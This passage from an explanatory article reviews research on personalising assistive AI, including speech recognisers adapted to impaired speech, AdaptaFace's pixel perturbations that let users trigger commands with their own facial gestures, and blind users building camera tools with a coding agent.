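S, D and I are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "could you pass me the salt please" and the caption reads "could you ask me for the salt". The recogniser has replaced "pass" with "ask", left out "please" and inserted "for", which makes three errors in seven words, or 43 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because inserted words count as errors but do not increase N.

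Word error rate gives every error the same weight. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) gives the example of "I want ice cream" transcribed as "I want I scream". The error rate is 50 per cent, but nobody will notice the mistake if a synthetic voice reads the text aloud. Turning "I can't eat nuts" into "I can eat nuts" scores only 25 per cent, but could put someone with a nut allergy in hospital. Researchers often add the character error rate, which applies the same formula to characters and penalises near misses less.

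### Captions that improve through correction

Wu and Jain (2026), in *EvolveCaptions*, describe a system that adapts to a deaf or hard-of-hearing speaker during conversations with a hearing partner:

1. The speaker talks, and a recogniser shows live captions.
2. The hearing partner corrects wrong words or marks doubtful ones. The speaker can accept, change or undo each correction.
3. GPT-4 writes a short clause around each corrected word. If the caption said "fok" instead of "fork", the clause might be "She picked up the fork from the table."
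4. The speaker records the clauses, and can skip any of them.
5. The system fine-tunes the speaker's own copy of the recogniser on the recordings, which takes less than a minute.

EvolveCaptions trains only on clauses whose wording is already known, so it does not learn an error as correct when the partner misses it. This avoids a weakness of learning from edited drafts, where text that the user leaves alone looks approved.

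Twelve deaf or hard-of-hearing people tested the system in remote sessions of about 90 minutes, with six hearing people as their partners. Each speaker read five scripts of about 600 words, and the system updated the recogniser after each of the first four. The median word error rate fell from 49.5 per cent on the first script to 34.5 per cent on the last, and error rates fell for all 12 speakers. The median speaker had recorded about four and a half minutes of speech.

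On the final recordings, the adapted recogniser also beat the original one for every speaker, so clearer speech or an easier script can't explain all of the improvement. It also beat a version fine-tuned on five minutes of other people's impaired speech, although those people had different conditions. Wu and Jain did not test a version fine-tuned on five minutes of ordinary sentences from the same speakers, which would show whether choosing phrases based on the recogniser's errors helps.

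An error rate of 34.5 per cent still means about 207 errors in a 600-word script. Part of the problem may be that the recogniser, Whisper-base, is small. Wu and Jain chose it because they could retrain it quickly between scripts. Without any fine-tuning, the error rate on Condado's speech fell from 49.2 per cent with the medium version of Whisper to 30.4 per cent with the large one.

### Who does the correcting

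The hearing partners made an average of 72 corrections or markings per session. The four scripts totaled about 2,400 words, and at these error rates the captions must have contained roughly 1,000 errors, so the partners dealt with only a small share. One focused on recurring errors. Another marked doubtful words first and corrected them later.

The four and a half minutes don't include the time the speakers spent reviewing prompts, repeating recordings and waiting. One speaker called recording tiring. They were generally willing to record for work meetings, where a mistake could matter, but less willing for casual conversation. They also expected to record less as the captions improved.

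Only a listener who understands the speaker can correct a caption, so the people best able to help are often those who need the captions least. Several speakers wanted help from family or long-standing colleagues, and one didn't want to burden colleagues or friends at all. Some worried that a partner's correction could change their meaning. EvolveCaptions addresses this by giving the speaker the final say, but checking corrections adds another task for the speaker.

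### Personal recognisers with hours of recordings

Longer recordings can produce much better results. Condado has cerebral palsy, and strangers usually can't follow his speech. He recorded 3 hours and 22 minutes of European Portuguese, in 765 passages, and used them to train an adapter for Whisper's large model on his own computer. Lobo then wrote 100 new sentences without seeing the training texts. The adapter reduced the word error rate on these sentences from 30.4 to 12.4 per cent, and the character error rate from 15.6 to 5.4 per cent.

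Condado and Lobo point out that about seven words in eight are now correct. But if each word were equally and independently likely to be wrong, only about 27 per cent of ten-word sentences would have no errors (0.876¹⁰). The low character error rate suggests that many of the errors are small. Condado now uses the recogniser in an app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice, after an average delay of 1.85 seconds on a local network. He also hears the output, so he can repeat a sentence if it comes out wrong. He reports that the app works well in conversation, but he and Lobo have not yet measured its accuracy there.

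Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, had far more data from one German speaker with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours, with long breaks because recording took so much effort. The researchers fine-tuned the whole of Whisper's large model and put it in a phone app, where the speaker could correct its mistakes. The table shows the word error rates:

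| Recordings used for training | Reading aloud | Everyday use of the app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |

With 1.4 hours of read recordings, the recogniser looked nearly ready when the speaker read aloud, but it still made more than one error for every three words in everyday use. A developer who tested only on reading would have stopped too early. With all the read recordings, the error rate in everyday use fell to 7.8 per cent. That figure may be too low, because the speaker made the reference text for this test by correcting the app's transcripts, and any mistake the speaker overlooked would count as correct.

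Adapters made 15 to 39 per cent more errors than full fine-tuning with the same amount of training data. Huber and colleagues suggest that this speech differed too much from what Whisper had learned for a small adapter to capture the difference. Condado's adapter worked well, but the original model recognised his speech much better to begin with.

Recognising short, predictable commands takes much less data. In Google's *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues, 2021), 100 people each recorded 50 short phrases. Personalising the model to each speaker raised the median success rate with a voice-controlled home system from 40 to 81 per cent.

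### A personal model or a better general one

Some people can't easily record even 50 phrases, because their condition affects their reading, memory or stamina. A general recogniser trained on many people with impaired speech would spare them the effort. Two studies tested both approaches with the same type of model. The table gives average word error rates:

| Further training | Eight speakers with dysarthria | Google's speakers |
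|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 38.2% |
| Other people with impaired speech | 49.3% | 26.4% |
| The user's own speech | 36.5% | 11.3% |

Personal training was clearly better in both *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024). It can also be very specific to the person. When Raja and colleagues tested a recogniser tuned to one speaker on another speaker, the error rate was 136 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the second speaker's own recogniser.

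A more capable general model can make up much of the difference. Tobin and colleagues added about 1,000 hours of impaired speech to the training of a much larger recogniser, and its error rate fell from 28.8 to 17.5 per cent with no loss of accuracy on typical speech. They conclude that such a model may be good enough for many people with mild impairments, while people with severe impairments or specialised vocabulary may still need their own models.

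A test from November 2026 supports this. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke. They grouped 124 new speakers by how well ordinary Whisper recognised them, then tested the trained recogniser on sentences that were not in the training data. For the easiest group, the character error rate fell from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent. The hardest group gained most, with a fall from 51.9 to 30.6 per cent, but the recogniser still got almost a third of their characters wrong. The system's overall score in a public competition, 7.8 per cent, does not show this difference between groups.

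Nguyen and colleagues also found that testing on familiar sentences can make a recogniser look more accurate than it is. The error rate for new speakers was 2.6 per cent on sentences that other people had said in the training data and 6.4 per cent on new ones. For speakers in the training data, it was 5.0 per cent on new sentences. Including some of a person's recordings among 950 hours of other speech therefore seems to help only a little, and does not replace training a model on that person.

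The two approaches can be combined. Raja and colleagues first trained a recogniser on other people with dysarthria and then on the user. It needed about half as many of the user's recordings (128 instead of 256) to match a model trained only on that user. With all the data, both had an average error rate of 36.5 per cent. Their headline figure of 32.6 per cent uses the best of several starting models for each user, which a new user could identify only by testing them all. The benefit may vary, since *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (Xiao, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found that training on several Mandarin speakers together reduced errors by up to 13.15 per cent compared with training on one.

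The best approach is probably to start everyone on a general model trained on data that includes impaired speech, and let people add their own recordings if it still fails them. People with a progressive condition may have to record again as their speech changes, or their personal model will become less accurate.

### Changing the picture instead of the recogniser

People who can't use their hands reliably can control a device with facial gestures, but recognisers expect standard ones. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptaFace*, interviewed 12 people with motor impairments about this. One had muscles too weak to lift the corners of the mouth, and another had sometimes lost feeling in half the face. AdaptaFace lets people use the movements they can make, without retraining the recogniser:

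1. The user records a comfortable movement, such as a slight pout, and links it to a command.
2. The system assigns it a target, which is a facial movement that the recogniser already supports.
3. During use, the system compares each camera frame with the recorded movement. It needs three matching frames in a row.
4. It then makes small changes to the pixels so that the recogniser outputs the target, which triggers the command.

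The changes come from a technique that researchers usually study as an attack on image recognition. If x is the camera frame and y* is the target, the system looks for the change δ that minimises

L( f(x + δ), y* ), with no value in δ larger than ε in either direction

Here f is a model that stands in for the recogniser, and L measures how far its output is from the target. In the researchers' tests on stored images, ε was 8/255, so no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

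Sixteen people with motor impairments used the system to swipe, click and zoom. They completed 59.7 per cent of the actions with the ordinary recogniser and 90.5 per cent with AdaptaFace. The gain depended on whose gestures they used:

| Gesture | Target | Ordinary recogniser | AdaptaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the preset list | Fixed | 77.3% | 94.8% |
| From the preset list | Best match | 77.6% | 92.7% |
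| The user's own | Fixed | 27.9% | 82.4% |
| The user's own | Best match | 55.8% | 91.9% |

The low scores in the third row are unsurprising, because the ordinary recogniser was not designed for gestures that people had made up. The improvement of 15 to 18 points on the preset gestures is a fairer measure of the gain in reliability. The other two rows show how many more movements became usable.

Fatigue was a major reason participants disliked standard gestures. One said that "opening the mouth wide is very tiring" for many people with severe impairments. Another could use a smaller version of the same movement with AdaptaFace, and a third found the system less tiring. Average workload on a standard questionnaire fell from 5.61 to 4.21, and the physical demand score fell by 1.33. But the sessions lasted only 30 to 60 minutes, with breaks, so they can't show how people would feel after a full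 day. Someone's pout may also be weaker in the evening than when they recorded it, so the researchers recommend letting people keep several alternative gestures.

Altering the picture may not have been necessary. By the third step, the system has already identified the gesture, so a simpler program could trigger the command directly. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but argue that their method is for applications that take commands only from an existing recogniser. Even there, the stand-in has to be very similar to the recogniser. In the study, both were the same model, and success at strengthening a gesture rose from 32.4 to 75.9 per cent. When the researchers used one model to alter stored images and a different one to read them, it rose only from 24.1 to 26.7 per cent.

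AdaptaFace also compares movements using only eight measurements of the face. It cannot detect a movement that changes none of them, just as a reward model cannot represent a need for which it has no feature. The researchers counted completed actions but did not report how often talking or yawning triggered a command by accident.

### Ability-based design

EvolveCaptions and AdaptaFace both follow ability-based design, which Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues set out in 2011. Its principle is that a system should adapt to what its users can do. The deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers in Wu and Jain's study were used to adapting to ordinary captions instead. They slowed down, exaggerated their pronunciation, rehearsed, moved somewhere quieter, or gave up and typed.

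The principle leaves open who should adapt the system. Recording clauses and registering gestures takes effort, even if it helps later. A system that adapts automatically avoids this but usually has to monitor the user. Elavsky, Vindedal and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards softerware* that such monitoring can threaten people's privacy and their control over the result.

Elavsky and colleagues propose giving people a menu of changes described in everyday terms, such as larger text. When three people with low vision adjusted the same page of charts, all of them enlarged the text, but their other choices conflicted. One chose grey charts on white and another chose grey charts in dark mode, so no single design would have suited both. Users can choose only from the options included in the menu, and the researchers cut these from 195 kinds to 33 to avoid overwhelming people. They rejected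 the more flexible alternative of having users program their own interfaces because it would demand too much technical knowledge.

### Blind people who program their own tools

AI coding agents reduce that demand, because a user can describe a program in ordinary language. Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, gave five blind or low-vision people an app called ProgramAT. The user describes a tool that works with the phone's camera, the agent GitHub Copilot writes it, and the user tries it and asks for changes. Over two months the five built 37 tools, including one that finds an Uber, one that separates junk mail from letters worth opening, and one that describes people's hand gestures. A tool like this doesn't need to learn from the user's past behaviour, because the user states what it should do.

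Users have to know what to ask for, and learning this took practice. None of one participant's first five tools worked well. He had been dictating everything that came to mind, and the agent treated passing remarks as requirements. He later wrote a more careful description of a car finder, which became his most successful tool. Another participant got better results from short requests followed by many small corrections.

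Testing is harder for someone who can't see what the camera sees. The participant who built the mail sorter first tried it on letters she already knew. This catches some errors, but a tool that reads familiar letters correctly can still misread a new one without the user noticing, the danger Hu and colleagues raised about assistive agents.

Some failures were hard to diagnose because the cause was hidden in the code or in the AI model it used. One participant wanted a tool to describe where food was on a plate using clock positions. ProgramAT's standing instructions allowed only the upper half of the clock because they were written for navigation, where the lower half would be behind the user. When another participant asked for a faster car finder, Copilot switched to a quicker model, and the tool became much less accurate.

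All five participants were experienced with technology and co-wrote the study, so their results better reflect what is possible than what most blind people would achieve. Servers, AI models and Copilot also cost money. One participant expected people without programming experience to get stuck when a tool failed and their corrections didn't help. Sharing tools would spare such users some of this work. Even in this small group, two people separately built car finders, and one of those two and a third person each built a tool for checking chess moves.
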